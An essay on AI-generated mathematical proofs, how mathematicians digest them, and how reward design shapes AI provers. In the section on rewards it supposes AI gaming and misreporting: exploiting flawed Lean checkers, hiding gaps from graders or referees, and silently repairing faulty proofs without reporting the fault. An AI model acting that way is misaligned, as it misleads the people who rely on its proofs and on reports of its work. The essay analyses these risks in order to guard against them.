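Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, asked AI models to write ordinary-language proofs of all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*, the Greek textbook that builds geometry and number theory from a few assumptions. For each proposition, a model received the statement and a list of what it could cite, which included Euclid's definitions, postulates and "common notions" (such as that equals added to equals are equal), and all earlier propositions. It did not see Euclid's proof. Claude Opus 4.6 went through the whole book three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each.

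Li and colleagues compared the citations in the models' proofs with those in Thomas Heath's standard English translation. In Heath's text, 13 percent of citations go to definitions, postulates and common notions, and the rest go to earlier propositions. For Claude Opus and Fable the share was about 40 percent, and for GPT-6 Astra it was over 47 percent. When the models cited propositions, they tended to cite ones from earlier in the book than Heath's text does. Li and colleagues call this pattern "building from the ground up".

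They also measured how similar two proofs' citations were by dividing the number of sources both cite by the number that at least one cites. The average was 0.68 between two runs of Claude Opus and 0.37 between Claude Opus and Heath. Telling GPT-6 Astra to prefer established propositions made almost no difference.

Proposition 18 of Book V is their example of a complete mismatch. In modern notation, it says that if a/b = c/d, then (a + b)/b = (c + d)/d. Euclid argues by contradiction from three earlier propositions, while the AI proof goes back to the definition of equal ratios. Two ratios a : b and c : d are equal if, for all whole numbers m and n, ma is greater than, equal to or less than nb exactly when mc is greater than, equal to or less than nd. The proposition can be checked from this definition in a few lines:

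1. We have to compare m(a + b) with nb, and m(c + d) with nd.
2. If n is at most m, then m(a + b) is greater than nb, because mb alone is at least nb. The same holds for c and d.
3. If n is greater than m, subtract mb from both sides. The question is now how ma compares with (n − m)b. Since a : b and c : d are equal ratios, the answer is the same for mc and (n − m)d.

This proof arguably explains the proposition better than Euclid's, which also assumes without proof that a certain fourth magnitude exists. So a proof from first principles can be easier to understand than one that relies on established results.

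The 40 percent figure may also partly reflect differences in citation. Li and colleagues told the models to list everything they used, while Heath's text leaves many obvious definitions uncited. An AI judge found that about 68 percent of the Claude Opus proofs followed the same argument as Euclid's and differed only in how much detail they cited. The similarity scores are weak evidence of an AI style, because two runs of one model should resemble each other more than they resemble a different author's work. Testing for an AI style would require knowing how similar two independent human proofs are, and the study has only one human text.

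Neither study tested readers. Li and colleagues expect proofs with distant citations to be harder to follow. This is plausible, because people prove general results partly so that they don't have to remember how they got there, and an AI model has less need to do this. Testing it would require giving people both kinds of proof and seeing what they can do afterwards.

### Short proofs and clear proofs

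Heather Macbeth, a mathematician who works on formalization, compared AI-written Lean proofs with versions she had cleaned up by hand. Macbeth (2025), in *Proofs and the tools they use*, took her examples from the technical reports of AI developers. She found that the AI systems often did not seem to know how much Lean's automatic commands could do. An invented example shows this fault:

```
theorem sum_diff (x y : ℝ) (h1 : x + y = 10) (h2 : x - y = 4) : x = 7 := by
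  have h3 : 2 * x = 14 := by linarith
  have h4 : y = 3 := by linarith
  have h5 : x = 7 := by linarith
  exact h5
```

The command `linarith` solves problems about linear equations and inequalities, so it can prove the theorem by itself:

```
theorem sum_diff (x y : ℝ) (h1 : x + y = 10) (h2 : x - y = 4) : x = 7 := by
  linarith
```

An experienced reader can see from the short version that the problem is just linear arithmetic. A beginner might learn more from `h3`, because adding the two equations to get 2x = 14 is how a person would solve the problem. The line `h4` is useless. Only `h3` explains anything, but it would count as waste under Aryal's first measure because the proof doesn't need it.

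One of Macbeth's real examples is a competition problem from 1987. It asks for the value of 3x²y² if x and y are whole numbers, possibly negative, with

y² + 3x²y² = 30x² + 517.

Macbeth's version notes that y² can be at most 517, so y lies between −22 and 22, and then lets Lean try every case. This is easy to follow, but it does not show why there is an answer. The usual competition solution rewrites the equation as

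(3x² + 1)(y² − 10) = 507.

Since 3x² + 1 is a factor of 507 = 3 × 13 × 13 and is not divisible by 3, it must be 1, 13 or 169. Only 13 works, which gives x² = 4 and y² = 49, so the answer is 588. Someone who learns this solution can try the same factoring on other equations.

Macbeth prefers proofs with a few large steps, each using a standard algorithm for a clearly defined task. She says such proofs are hard for people to write but easy to read. In April 2025 she saw few AI proofs of this kind, and noted that developers had trained the systems to find proofs but had not rewarded them for writing good ones. Her examples predate the models that produced the results of 2026, though Aryal's figures suggest that unnecessary claims are still common.

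Most people who study a major AI proof will not read it line by line. They will rely on someone who has worked out its idea, simplified it and connected it to familiar mathematics. Tao calls this work "digestion". How digestion went in 2026 depended a lot on what the AI system had produced.

### The Jacobian conjecture: forgetting a root

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps given by polynomials, such as the map that takes (x, y) to (x + y², y). The Jacobian of a map is a formula for how the map stretches small regions. If it is a constant other than zero, the map is invertible near every point, so nearby points never land in the same place. The conjecture was that the map must then be invertible as a whole.

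On 19 July 2026, Levent Alpöge posted a counterexample that he had found with Claude Fable. It takes a point (x, y, z) to the point with these three coordinates:

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The counterexample's Jacobian is −2 everywhere, but it takes both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check this with pencil and paper, so the result was never in doubt, but nobody could see from the formulas why it works. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, Tao calculated that a typical map of this degree has 120 adjustable numbers in each coordinate, while the Jacobian condition amounts to about 1,299 equations, which made the example look like "a massive miracle".

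The explanation that emerged within days starts from school algebra. Marking one root of a cubic polynomial, such as the root 0 of t(t − 1)(t − 2), amounts to writing the cubic as a linear factor t times a quadratic (t − 1)(t − 2). Multiplying the factors out erases the mark, because the product is the same whether the marked root was 0, 1 or 2. But if the cubic changes only slightly, its roots move only slightly, and we can still tell which one was marked, provided it does not meet another root. Erasing the mark is therefore invertible near every point but not as a whole. In November, *Ramification divisors and twisted Nambu brackets of Keller maps* (2026) put the whole counterexample in one sentence: the points of the space are cubics with a marked simple root, and the map erases the mark.

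The collection of all such marked cubics has too many dimensions, and it is not ordinary space. Tao had to cut it down to a three-dimensional slice that is. If the linear factor has coefficients a and b, and the quadratic has coefficients c, d and e, two equations define the slice:

a²e − abd + cb² = 1

ad + bc = 1

When a is not zero, we can solve the second equation for d and the first for e, which leaves b and c free. When a is zero, the equations become cb² = 1 and bc = 1, so b and c must both be 1, and d and e are free. Each value of a therefore gives a flat plane, and Tao showed that the planes fit together smoothly into ordinary three-dimensional space. This works for only one of the three possible types of slice, and he wrote that he had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

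Tao wrote the post as an exercise for himself, and the original explanation was not his. *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line whose complement is affine space* (van Dobben de Bruyn, 2026) credits it to a comment that Andy Jiang posted the day after Alpöge's announcement. Jiang had also used AI to find it. Van Dobben de Bruyn, who did not use AI, then proved a general theorem about when spaces of this kind are ordinary space. Tao's type of slice is a special case, so one part of the miracle now has a geometric explanation.

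Other mathematicians found different ways to see the counterexample. David Speyer explained it using the tangent lines of a curve. A point outside a parabola lies on two of its tangent lines. For the curve behind Alpöge's example, a typical point lies on three, and the map's output doesn't show which one we started from. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) extends this picture to higher dimensions and gives counterexamples that are not just the old ones with extra coordinates added. Gao reports coming up with the main idea and framework, with Claude helping with the proofs and the writing. Arno van den Essen, who wrote the standard book on the conjecture, later published *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026).

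This is a clear success by Thurston's standard, because people can state the idea in a sentence, derive the formulas from it and build new examples. It succeeded partly because the result takes the form of three short formulas, which give people something definite to explain. The marked-root construction does not settle the two-variable case of the conjecture, which is still open.

### Unit distances: larger number systems

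OpenAI presented its disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture as a written paper in May 2026. Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. His best construction was a square grid, and he conjectured that no arrangement could do much better.

A grid works well because some whole numbers are the hypotenuse of many right-angled triangles. The distance 65, for example, is the length of the steps (16, 63), (25, 60), (33, 56), (39, 52) and (0, 65). Counting reversed signs and swapped coordinates, each point of a large grid has 36 others at distance exactly 65. If we shrink the grid by a factor of 65, these distances all become 1. Multiplying 65 by the prime 17 gives the distance 1,105, at which each point has 108 neighbors. This triples the number of neighbors, but the distance is 17 times as long and the grid has to be much larger, so grids give only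 slightly more than n unit distances, even when n is very large.

The grid is built from the Gaussian integers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is a square root of −1. OpenAI's model replaced them with a sequence of larger and larger number systems. Ordinarily the root discriminant, which measures how spread out such a system is, can grow with the system's size and leave too few unit distances. The model used a construction from the 1960s that keeps the root discriminant bounded. As a result, for some fixed ε > 0 and infinitely many n, there are arrangements of n points with at least n¹⁺ᵋ unit distances.

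Noga Alon, Thomas Bloom and seven other mathematicians extracted this idea in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026). They gave a shorter version of the proof and showed that Erdős's grid is the simplest case of the same method. They also pointed out that the new part was using the sequence of number systems for this problem, not building it.

At least one expert, Jacob Tsimerman, had come close, according to a comment on the Substack blog vzocca that quotes the paper. He had tried to build a counterexample from number systems of limited size and had thought of letting the size grow, but this is "a very scary dynamic and often doesn't work out". If the quotation is accurate, experts learned from the proof that an approach they knew about, and had good reason to avoid, can succeed. This would be hard to learn from a bare statement that the conjecture is false.

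Other mathematicians also improved the result quickly. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) noted that OpenAI's paper did not give a value for ε, which would be very small. Gizmodo's *An OpenAI Model Disproved a Famous Math Conjecture* reports that Will Sawin received the proof at the start of a weekend and had decided by Monday to write a paper improving it. *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026) appeared the same month.

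### The Riemann hypothesis: from 17 million lines to 300,000

In her slides, Macbeth quoted a nightmare that Alex Kontorovich described in 2023, in which an AI system proves the Riemann hypothesis in a million lines of incomprehensible code and mathematicians spend the rest of their lives trying to understand it. The proof that Alpöge released in November 2026 was 17 million lines long.

McBurnett reports that within ten days, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in a shorter form of about 300,000 lines, with a guide for readers. This supports Alpöge's bet that most of the original was unnecessary. The new version is still more than three times as long as the formal proof of Scholze's theorem.

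People also began to produce explanations in ordinary language, mostly with AI:

| Who | What they produced | Who drafted it |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Rubinstein, University of Waterloo | A 265-page exposition, then a 45-page outline of the shortened proof | Claude, Codex and Gemini wrote the exposition at his direction |
| Jimmie Adriazola, Arizona State University | A 73-page account that lists the steps it still takes on trust | Claude, under his direction |
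| Bartosz Naskręcki | An interactive map of the proof, linked to the Lean code | Not stated by McBurnett |

These are impressive for ten days' work, but it is less clear what idea people have extracted from them. McBurnett's survey describes the documents but names no central idea comparable to the marked root or the growing number systems. In reactions Torres collected just after the announcement, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Aaronson expected that distilling its ideas would take years. Alpöge himself thinks the main lesson is that mathematicians still lack the right concepts, since "any real difficulty is an indication our setup is just dumb at the moment".

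There is some evidence that others can reuse the method. Within ten days, the company Axiom extended it to the corresponding hypothesis for whole families of number systems, assuming three published theorems. People do this sort of thing once they understand a proof. But if AI agents did most of the work, the extension doesn't show that any person understands the method, only that it can be extended.

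AI also helped people find the errors in Masullo's draft. About ninety people and their coding agents formalized it and found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also found that the whole claim depends on one step that is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Anyone who wants to repair the draft now knows where to start, and referees would have taken much longer to find this out.

### Whose understanding counts

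Axiom's extension raises the question of whether Claude, or any other AI system, understands the Riemann proof. In *Mathematical Understanding*, Avigad (2026) offers a way to answer it by arguing that to understand mathematics is to have certain abilities. Someone who understands a proof can justify each step, see how one might have found the proof, and find others like it.

His first example uses the same number system as Erdős's grid. Both 5 and 13 are sums of two squares, and so is their product, 65 = 8² + 1² = 7² + 4². This always happens, and one can prove it by multiplying out:

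(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

Avigad finds that the first proof leaves the result mysterious. The second proof treats a² + b² as the norm of the Gaussian integer a + bi, which is the product of a + bi and its conjugate, a − bi. The norm of a product is the product of the norms, so multiplying two sums of two squares must give another sum of two squares.

On Avigad's account, the second proof provides more understanding if it lets people do more. A teacher could test this by asking whether the product of two numbers of the form a² + 2b² also has that form. A student who has understood the second proof can replace i with the square root of −2 and see at once that it does, while one who has only memorized the identity has to start again. For example, 3 = 1² + 2 × 1² and 11 = 3² + 2 × 1², and their product is 33 = 5² + 2 × 2².

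Avigad thinks a theory of understanding can set aside whether these abilities belong to a student, a research community, a conventional program or a neural network. By this standard, Claude has some understanding of the Riemann proof, because it has shortened the proof and explained it at different lengths, with people directing it. But abilities come in degrees, and these tasks stay close to the original proof. Claude would give better evidence of understanding if it could say which parts of the argument are essential and predict correctly where the method will fail.

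Someone who shares Thurston's view can accept all this and still hold that what matters is whether *people* come to think more clearly. On this view, an AI system's understanding of a theorem is valuable if it helps people understand the theorem too. Otherwise, the work of helping them understand it remains to be done. Li and colleagues quote a September 2026 open letter in which 25 Fields Medalists similarly called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding.

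The two accounts are compatible, because Avigad's is about what understanding consists of and Thurston's is about whose understanding mathematics is for. Avigad ends by asking what is "distinctly important about our understanding", and does not claim that his theory answers this. The theory is still useful to people who care only about human understanding, because it gives them a way to check for it. They can see whether a reader who feels enlightened by Rubinstein's exposition can do anything new with the proof.

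### How to find out whether digestion can become routine

The three cases do not show what will happen to most AI proofs. They were among the most famous results of the year, and leading mathematicians dropped other work to study them. Few of the papers in OpenAI's October release will be studied by nine experts, or by one person for an entire weekend.

A fair test would start with a random sample of such papers, so that nobody could pick the ones with attractive ideas. Mathematicians in the relevant fields would have a fixed time to write an explanation of each proof, using any AI tools they liked. Other mathematicians would read the explanations and then, without AI, do tasks such as reconstructing the strategy from memory, finding an error planted in the proof, saying what goes wrong if one assumption is dropped, and adapting the method to a related problem. For comparison, some readers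 should get explanations written by AI alone, and others should get human-written papers of similar difficulty.

If readers of the AI proofs did about as well as readers of the human ones, and the explanations took weeks rather than years to write, we would have good reason to think that people's understanding can keep pace with AI proofs. If readers followed every step but could not adapt the method, the explanations would have conveyed little more than Lean's certificate. The test should also count the proofs that nobody managed to explain. Some of these might have no short explanation, like the coloring problem that first fails at 7,825. A large number of them would weaken the hope that better expositors, human or artificial, can make every machine proof understandable.

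## How each view would have AI provers built and used

Macbeth noticed in 2025 that developers had rewarded AI provers for finding proofs but not for writing good ones. Rewards strongly affect the proofs a system produces. The two views of mathematics imply different rewards, as well as different uses for the finished systems.

### A checker or a grader

Developers train provers largely by reinforcement learning. The model tries a problem many times, each attempt gets a score called the reward, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. In formal training, the model writes Lean code, and the reward is typically 1 if Lean accepts the proof and 0 if it doesn't. In informal training, the model writes prose, which people or other AI models grade.

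Formal training has worked well on problems with a clear statement. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) lists results on miniF2F, a set of competition and course problems. The reported share of problems solved rose from 29 percent in 2021 to 99.6 percent in July 2025, though the later systems often had far more attempts.

The main difficulty with formal training is that the reward provides little information. If Lean rejects every attempt at a hard theorem, all the attempts score 0 and the model learns nothing from them. Some developers therefore reward single steps, since Lean can show which steps of a failed proof were valid and where the first error occurred. Others use expert iteration, in which a program searches for proofs, the model trains on those that Lean accepts, and the improved model guides the next search.

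Formal training also needs a large supply of formal statements. *AI for mathematicians* (dsleo, 2025) explains that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof had one component for autoformalizing statements and another for proving them in Lean. A mistranslated statement often does little harm in training, because the model can still practise on the statement as written. A mistranslation matters much more when someone wants to claim a particular theorem. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, experts translated the problems for AlphaProof by hand.

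### From the 2025 Olympiad to the results of 2026

In October 2025 Buzzard described four public attempts at that year's Olympiad. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had their models write proofs in prose, while Harmonic and ByteDance had theirs write them in Lean. All four systems eventually solved the first five of the six problems and none solved the last, so the contest did not show that either approach was better at finding proofs.

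In comments collected in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*, Ernest Davis described Google's prose proofs as smooth and elegant enough for a textbook, and compared OpenAI's to the talk of an unpractised speaker who "regularly mutters reassurances". But he noticed that Google's model and every earlier one wrote in the same smooth style whether the proof was right or wrong. With a Lean proof, readers don't have to judge correctness from the writing.

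The two approaches were already starting to merge. Harmonic's Aristotle works out lemmas informally before it searches for a Lean proof. By 2026, developers could also give a general-purpose model access to Lean without training it as a prover. The table shows how people and AI systems produced and checked some of that year's main results.

| Result | How people and AI produced it | Formal checking |
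|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes, with an outside force | About 10,000 OpenAI agents worked at once for 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages | GPT-6 Astra wrote and checked a Lean version in another 17 hours |
| OpenAI's October papers | A model attempted about 4,000 problems, and most of the results came from a single prompt | Fewer than half the papers came with Lean code |
| Fermat's Last Theorem (formalization of a known proof) | Claude agents worked for eleven days, with occasional high-level direction from people | Lean, and a second check with nanoda |
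| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge guided Claude for months | Lean and several independent checkers |

The contrast between the October papers and the Riemann proof comes from a Quanta report that Torres summarizes. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) retells Alpöge's account, in which he led the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. So the least readable of these proofs was also the one where a mathematician did the most to direct the search.

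The October papers show the risk of releasing prose proofs without a complete check. On 7 October, the day after their release, OpenAI withdrew three of them because a sign error had invalidated a construction they shared. Prose also has advantages. Number theorists had worked through the proof about zeros above 7/8 within two weeks, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

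### What each reward favors

Suppose Lean accepts two proofs of a theorem, one with 4 lines and the other with 400. Both earn a reward of 1, so the reward doesn't train the model to produce the shorter proof or the one that explains more.

The reward also doesn't depend on whether a proof follows the argument someone wanted to check. Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT a correct proof that tr(A²) is never negative if A is a symmetric matrix, a square table of numbers that mirrors itself across its diagonal. The trace, tr, is the sum of the numbers on the diagonal. Their proof changes coordinates so that A is zero off the diagonal. If the diagonal entries are then λ₁, λ₂ and so on, tr(A²) is λ₁² + λ₂² + …, which cannot be negative.

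ChatGPT's Lean proof uses the fact that, for a symmetric matrix A, tr(A²) is the sum of the squares of all the entries, so it doesn't need to change coordinates. If the rows of A are (1, 2) and (2, −1), for example, this gives 1 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 10. The original method adds the squares of the eigenvalues, λ₁ = √5 and λ₂ = −√5, which gives 5 + 5 = 10. The new proof is arguably better because it needs less theory, but it does not check the argument that ChatGPT was asked to formalize.

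A checker can also reward the wrong thing if the statement or the surrounding software is faulty. Jiang and colleagues cite an audit of five collections of Lean problems and their variants that confirmed 398 defects by machine, including false statements and vacuously true theorems. Other researchers found that compiling the code and scanning its text for forbidden words could miss a hidden `sorry`. A model trained on such rewards may learn to exploit these loopholes.

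Graders of prose proofs make mistakes more often than formal proof checkers, and even a fairly reliable grader can do harm on hard problems. Suppose a grader passes 90 percent of correct proofs and only 5 percent of flawed ones, and that 10 of a model's 1,000 attempts are correct. It would pass about 9 correct proofs and about 50 flawed ones. About 85 percent of the rewarded proofs would be flawed, and training would make the model better at writing proofs with gaps that the grader misses.

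Requiring three such graders to agree would solve the problem if their mistakes were independent. On average, they would pass about seven of the correct proofs and only 0.1 of the flawed ones. But graders built on similar models probably miss many of the same gaps. For this reason, the mathematician Najib Idrissi, who often asks two or three models to criticize another model's argument, doesn't treat their agreement as independent confirmation.

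Penalties for wrong answers can also help. If a correct proof earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and a blank answer scores 0, submitting a proof raises a system's expected score only when the proof is more likely than not to be correct. First Proof, a series of tests for AI systems on unpublished research problems, adopted a similar rule in October 2026 because wrong proofs take up referees' time. A system could still gain by hiding a gap from the referees, so how well a penalty works depends on how reliably the people or models grading the proofs find errors.

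### Rewards for short, reusable and clear proofs

Once a checker has verified a proof, developers can reward other qualities. Length is the easiest to measure. GPT-f, an early language-model prover for the Metamath system, found 23 shorter proofs of known theorems that were accepted into Metamath's main library. Newer systems such as ImProver and ProofOptimizer simplify Lean proofs, and Lean checks each new version.

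People often welcome a shorter proof, as they did when Anthropic reduced the Riemann proof to 300,000 lines. But a reward for brevity would also favor a proof that checks every case automatically over a slightly longer one that contains an idea. In Macbeth's Olympiad problem from 1987, for example, a proof can omit the factoring, which is the part readers can use elsewhere.

Other systems try to reuse lemmas. LEGO-Prover extracts pieces of proofs that may be useful again, DreamProver combines lemmas from different problems, and ProofEvolve adds proof patterns to a shared library once the kernel has checked them. These methods can help a system prove more theorems, but that doesn't show that people would want the lemmas. A reward that only counted citations would be easy to exploit, since a model could split every proof into trivial lemmas and cite them all.

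Jiang and colleagues suggest testing whether a new lemma or definition simplifies problems that played no part in creating or scoring it. For example, a lemma that takes 30 lines to prove but shortens the proofs of ten such problems by 5 lines each saves 20 lines overall. This test measures usefulness better than citations do, although it is still a measure of length.

Clear explanation is the hardest quality to reward because somebody has to judge it. In the October round of First Proof, thirty experts marked anonymous solutions to ten problems, scoring correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. The best, ProofCouncil, reached the threshold for correctness on nine problems but got full marks for exposition on only four. GPT-6 Astra passed seven problems in a run that cost $36, while the run by ProofCouncil, a more elaborate system, cost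 $1,888.

Ten problems are too few to rank these systems precisely, but the gap between ProofCouncil's two scores shows that a system can be good at finding proofs but much worse at explaining them. Repeated revision does not always help, and in one case ProofCouncil's revision process replaced an argument with a worse one.

Having experts grade every training attempt would be far too slow. A faster method would be to give an explanation to a second, weaker model and use Lean to check whether that model can then prove related theorems. This would base the reward on Avigad's account of understanding as a set of abilities. It could still reward poor explanations, because a model may benefit from a long list of special cases that would teach a person very little. Developers would have to check regularly that the explanations also help human readers. Buzzard, whom dsleo quotes, wanted a system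 to "prove this theorem, correctly, and explain what makes the proof work".

### A programme for settling statements

Someone who holds the formal view would use AI provers to build something like the library the QED group imagined. The systems would autoformalize the existing literature, add what Mathlib is missing, and then try to prove or refute as many open statements as possible.

Bastounis and colleagues distinguish two ways to autoformalize the literature. One is to find any Lean proof of a known theorem, and the other, which is harder, is to translate a whole text faithfully, with all its definitions and arguments. The first is enough for a library of reliable theorems, but finding mistakes in published arguments requires the second, because an AI system might otherwise repair a faulty proof without reporting the fault.

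Both jobs depend on getting the definitions right. Theo, a system that turns research papers into Lean, defines the concepts that Mathlib lacks, then proves small lemmas to test whether the definitions behave as they should. For instance, a lemma that distance is the same in both directions would have exposed the faulty definition in the twin prime example. Prove2Me, the platform Anthropic used for Fermat's Last Theorem, is meant to save reading time by having people concentrate on the main statements while AI agents supply the lemmas.

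Trying to solve open problems in bulk is useful even when most attempts fail. The Formal Conjectures collection states research problems in Lean for people and AI systems to prove or refute, and their attempts sometimes reveal that a problem was stated wrongly. Another project ran an AI system on 700 of Erdős's problems that Bloom's website listed as open, and experts evaluated the promising answers. They counted 13 problems as addressed, but eight of these already had solutions in the literature, so the search was at least as useful for finding forgotten papers as for proving new theorems.

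This programme suits AI systems well because the checker can verify most of the work and agents can do it in parallel. But the programme doesn't specify what belongs in the library. A system that fills every gap it finds may produce thousands of correct lemmas that nobody needs, so the programme needs either human editors or one of the measures of importance, which are still untested.

### A programme for helping people think

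On the understanding view, people should choose the questions and use AI systems to help investigate them. A mathematician might ask for an example that breaks a tentative definition, a paper that already contains a needed lemma, or another proof of a familiar theorem. *How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics* (Burtsev, He and colleagues, 2026) describes similar uses, such as searching for counterexamples and suggesting intermediate steps.

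Idrissi (2026), of Université Paris Cité, writes in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* that he asks AI models to find references, explain unfamiliar mathematics, write code, look for counterexamples and prove things. He sees no reason to let a machine prove a paper's Lemma 3.2 but not its Theorem A. AI has also helped him return to years of notes on ideas he had put aside for later.

He reads AI arguments with more suspicion than those of a colleague whose work he knows. A model may make one mistake amid a lot of sensible mathematics, such as adding an assumption or using a theorem where it doesn't apply, and polished writing makes the mistake harder to find. He would trust a system more if evidence showed it made fewer errors than people, but he would keep auditing it, since it might perform differently after an update or in another subject. He finds the models poor at exposition because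 they spend paragraphs on elementary details and mention the main point only in passing.

Idrissi values concepts, structures and explanations above solved problems, and writes that a hundred times more theorems would not make his mathematical life a hundred times better. If an AI system settled a question that had bothered him for years, he would be interested but not satisfied until he understood why the answer was true. But he thinks that knowing a statement is true can be enormously valuable even if it brings no insight, so he accepts part of the case for settling statements.

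In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) reports using AI to prove and formalize theorems, write software, proofread papers and prepare teaching notes. He considers help with understanding ideas its most important use. Baker says AI is a fantastic tool for him "at this stage in my career", and Idrissi is also an established mathematician. Both can recognize a suspicious argument because they learned the subject without these systems, so their experience is weaker evidence of how the same habits would affect a student.

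A record of AI work on Erdős's problems up to June 2026 suggests that collaboration between humans and AI was common. Jiang and colleagues counted 116 problems with significant human involvement and 57 that AI had worked on largely alone with no comparable earlier work known. AI was used for formalization on 184 problems, literature searches on 77, and rewriting or exposition on only nine. These figures do not show how mathematicians in general use AI, because the categories overlap and include failed attempts, and a website about solving problems would be expected to contain few explanations.

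### Avigad's broader programme

Avigad objects to the idea that AI for mathematics means asking language models for proofs. In *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?*, posted on Proofs and Prompts in September 2026, he wrote that the race to settle famous conjectures was "sucking the air out of the room". He wants mathematicians to develop curated libraries, proof assistants, and new ways to interact and collaborate, and to use older forms of AI such as SAT solvers, which search for ways to satisfy a long list of logical conditions.

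Neural networks can also look for patterns in mathematical data, search for objects with unusual properties, and find the settings at which an equation starts to behave in an interesting way. Avigad thinks mathematicians have to explore these uses themselves because technology companies lack the expertise and have different interests. He expects future students to learn the basics of these tools, as they now learn some algebra and analysis whatever their specialty, though not every mathematician needs to become an expert.

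Avigad admits that these other methods have been far less successful than language models, but he points out that companies have spent billions of dollars on getting language models to prove theorems, orders of magnitude more than on the alternatives. This funding gap makes the comparison unfair, but it does not show that the alternatives would do as well with equal funding. Avigad asks only for a small fraction of mathematicians' time and energy, which seems reasonable when nobody knows what the methods could achieve.

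Avigad's list of tools doesn't belong entirely to either view. A SAT solver produced the 200-terabyte proof about coloring whole numbers, from which people learned almost nothing beyond the answer. Curated libraries help people who want reliable theorems and people who want well-chosen definitions. His main addition to the understanding programme is the idea that people should help design the tools as well as choose the questions.

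### Shared needs and competing claims

Both programmes need formal statements that match what people mean, libraries with good definitions, and AI systems that report when they have failed. Both can also use counterexamples and literature searches. An agent that formalizes a paper might also help the paper's readers if it reported every gap it filled and every argument it replaced.

The programmes compete most directly for experts' time. A specialist who spends a month checking AI-written definitions cannot spend that month explaining an AI proof, and few people in any field can do either job. Idrissi notes that somebody has to find the useful results among the many that AI produces, connect them and turn them into a theory. More computing power doesn't remove the shortage of experts' time, and agents that produce proofs faster make it worse.

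Proof search and explanation also compete for computing and developers' attention. The 10,000 agents that worked on Navier–Stokes could instead have looked for better proofs of known theorems, but a famous solution brings a company more publicity. A yes-or-no reward is much cheaper to provide than a good judgment of an explanation, so developers will probably keep improving proof search first unless someone pays for work on explanation.

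The hardest conflict is over whether AI should solve open problems. Jiang and colleagues report a warning by Hugo Duminil-Copin, a 2022 Fields medalist, that solving open conjectures quickly may cut out the failed attempts and tool-building through which researchers develop. People could reserve some problems for students or for slow human work, but anyone with access to a strong model could still solve them. Waiting is also bad for people who need the answer. Miller's primality test had depended on an unproved hypothesis for fifty years, and its users gained nothing from the delay.

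## What the profession should reward when proofs are plentiful

Mathematicians respond to rewards, and universities and prize committees mostly reward them for being the first to prove something. That made sense while hard theorems took years of work. In July 2026 Terence Tao told the International Congress of Mathematicians that this system would work badly once proofs became plentiful. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), an essay adapted from the lecture, he compares the present with the early twentieth century, when paradoxes forced mathematicians to write down axioms they had taken for granted. He thinks they will now have to write down their goals.

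### Five versions of one goal

Tao asks readers to assume that AI will soon handle a reasonable share of research tasks, and then works out what mathematicians want from solving problems. He begins with the obvious goal and adds a condition whenever he finds a way to meet the goal that would leave mathematicians dissatisfied.

| Goal | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|
| Solve as many open problems as possible | Many solutions are wrong, like the supposed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis that mathematicians keep getting by email |
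| Also verify the solutions | Nobody understands the proof, including the person who prompted the AI system |
| Also explain them clearly | Other mathematicians never digest the result or use it in their own work |
| Also have the community digest and accept them | The result keeps its first form and never reaches the textbooks |
| Also make them part of the standard theory | Tao marks this version "final attempt?" |

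When Tao wrote the essay in August, the Erdős problems website already had dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of which no expert had volunteered to vouch for. He warned that a major result might soon have a verified proof that nobody could explain, and the Riemann proof came three months later.

His least obvious point is that an explanation can be too polished. Human authors leave traces of what they found hard, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and these show readers where to slow down. Tao includes a page from a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain that he covered in frustrated notes when he was young. He came to understand how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers. This doesn't show that rough writing is better, since a less determined student might have given up. But an AI explanation that treats every step as equally easy leaves out useful signs of where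 the difficulty lies.

In the last stage, which Tao calls canonicalization, mathematicians restate a result in its natural generality, replace its first proof with the right one, and connect it to the rest of the subject, as they did with Galois's theory of equations. Tao considers this the slowest and most valuable stage, and the hardest for AI to speed up. The evidence since August is mixed, because Claude has helped to shorten the Riemann proof a great deal, but a shorter proof isn't necessarily the right one.

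Someone who holds the formal view could stop at the second row of the table, after solving and verifying. The three later conditions all require something to happen to people, not just to a proof.

### From scarce proofs to plentiful ones

For a long time, mathematicians could simply aim to solve hard problems, because their other goals tended to advance at the same time. Solving a hard problem usually took a new technique, which other people then learned, taught to students and explained in textbooks. The number of hard problems solved was therefore a fair indication of progress on the other goals.

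Goodhart's law applies once people pursue such an indicator for its own sake, and Tao gives a technical and an economic reason why AI makes this likely. The technical reason is that generative AI is good at producing output that looks satisfactory, and so at scoring well on a measure without achieving what it is supposed to measure. The economic reason is that AI companies profit from achievements that are easy to quote. Lean rejects proofs that only look right, but a proof it accepts can be correct without explaining why the theorem is true.

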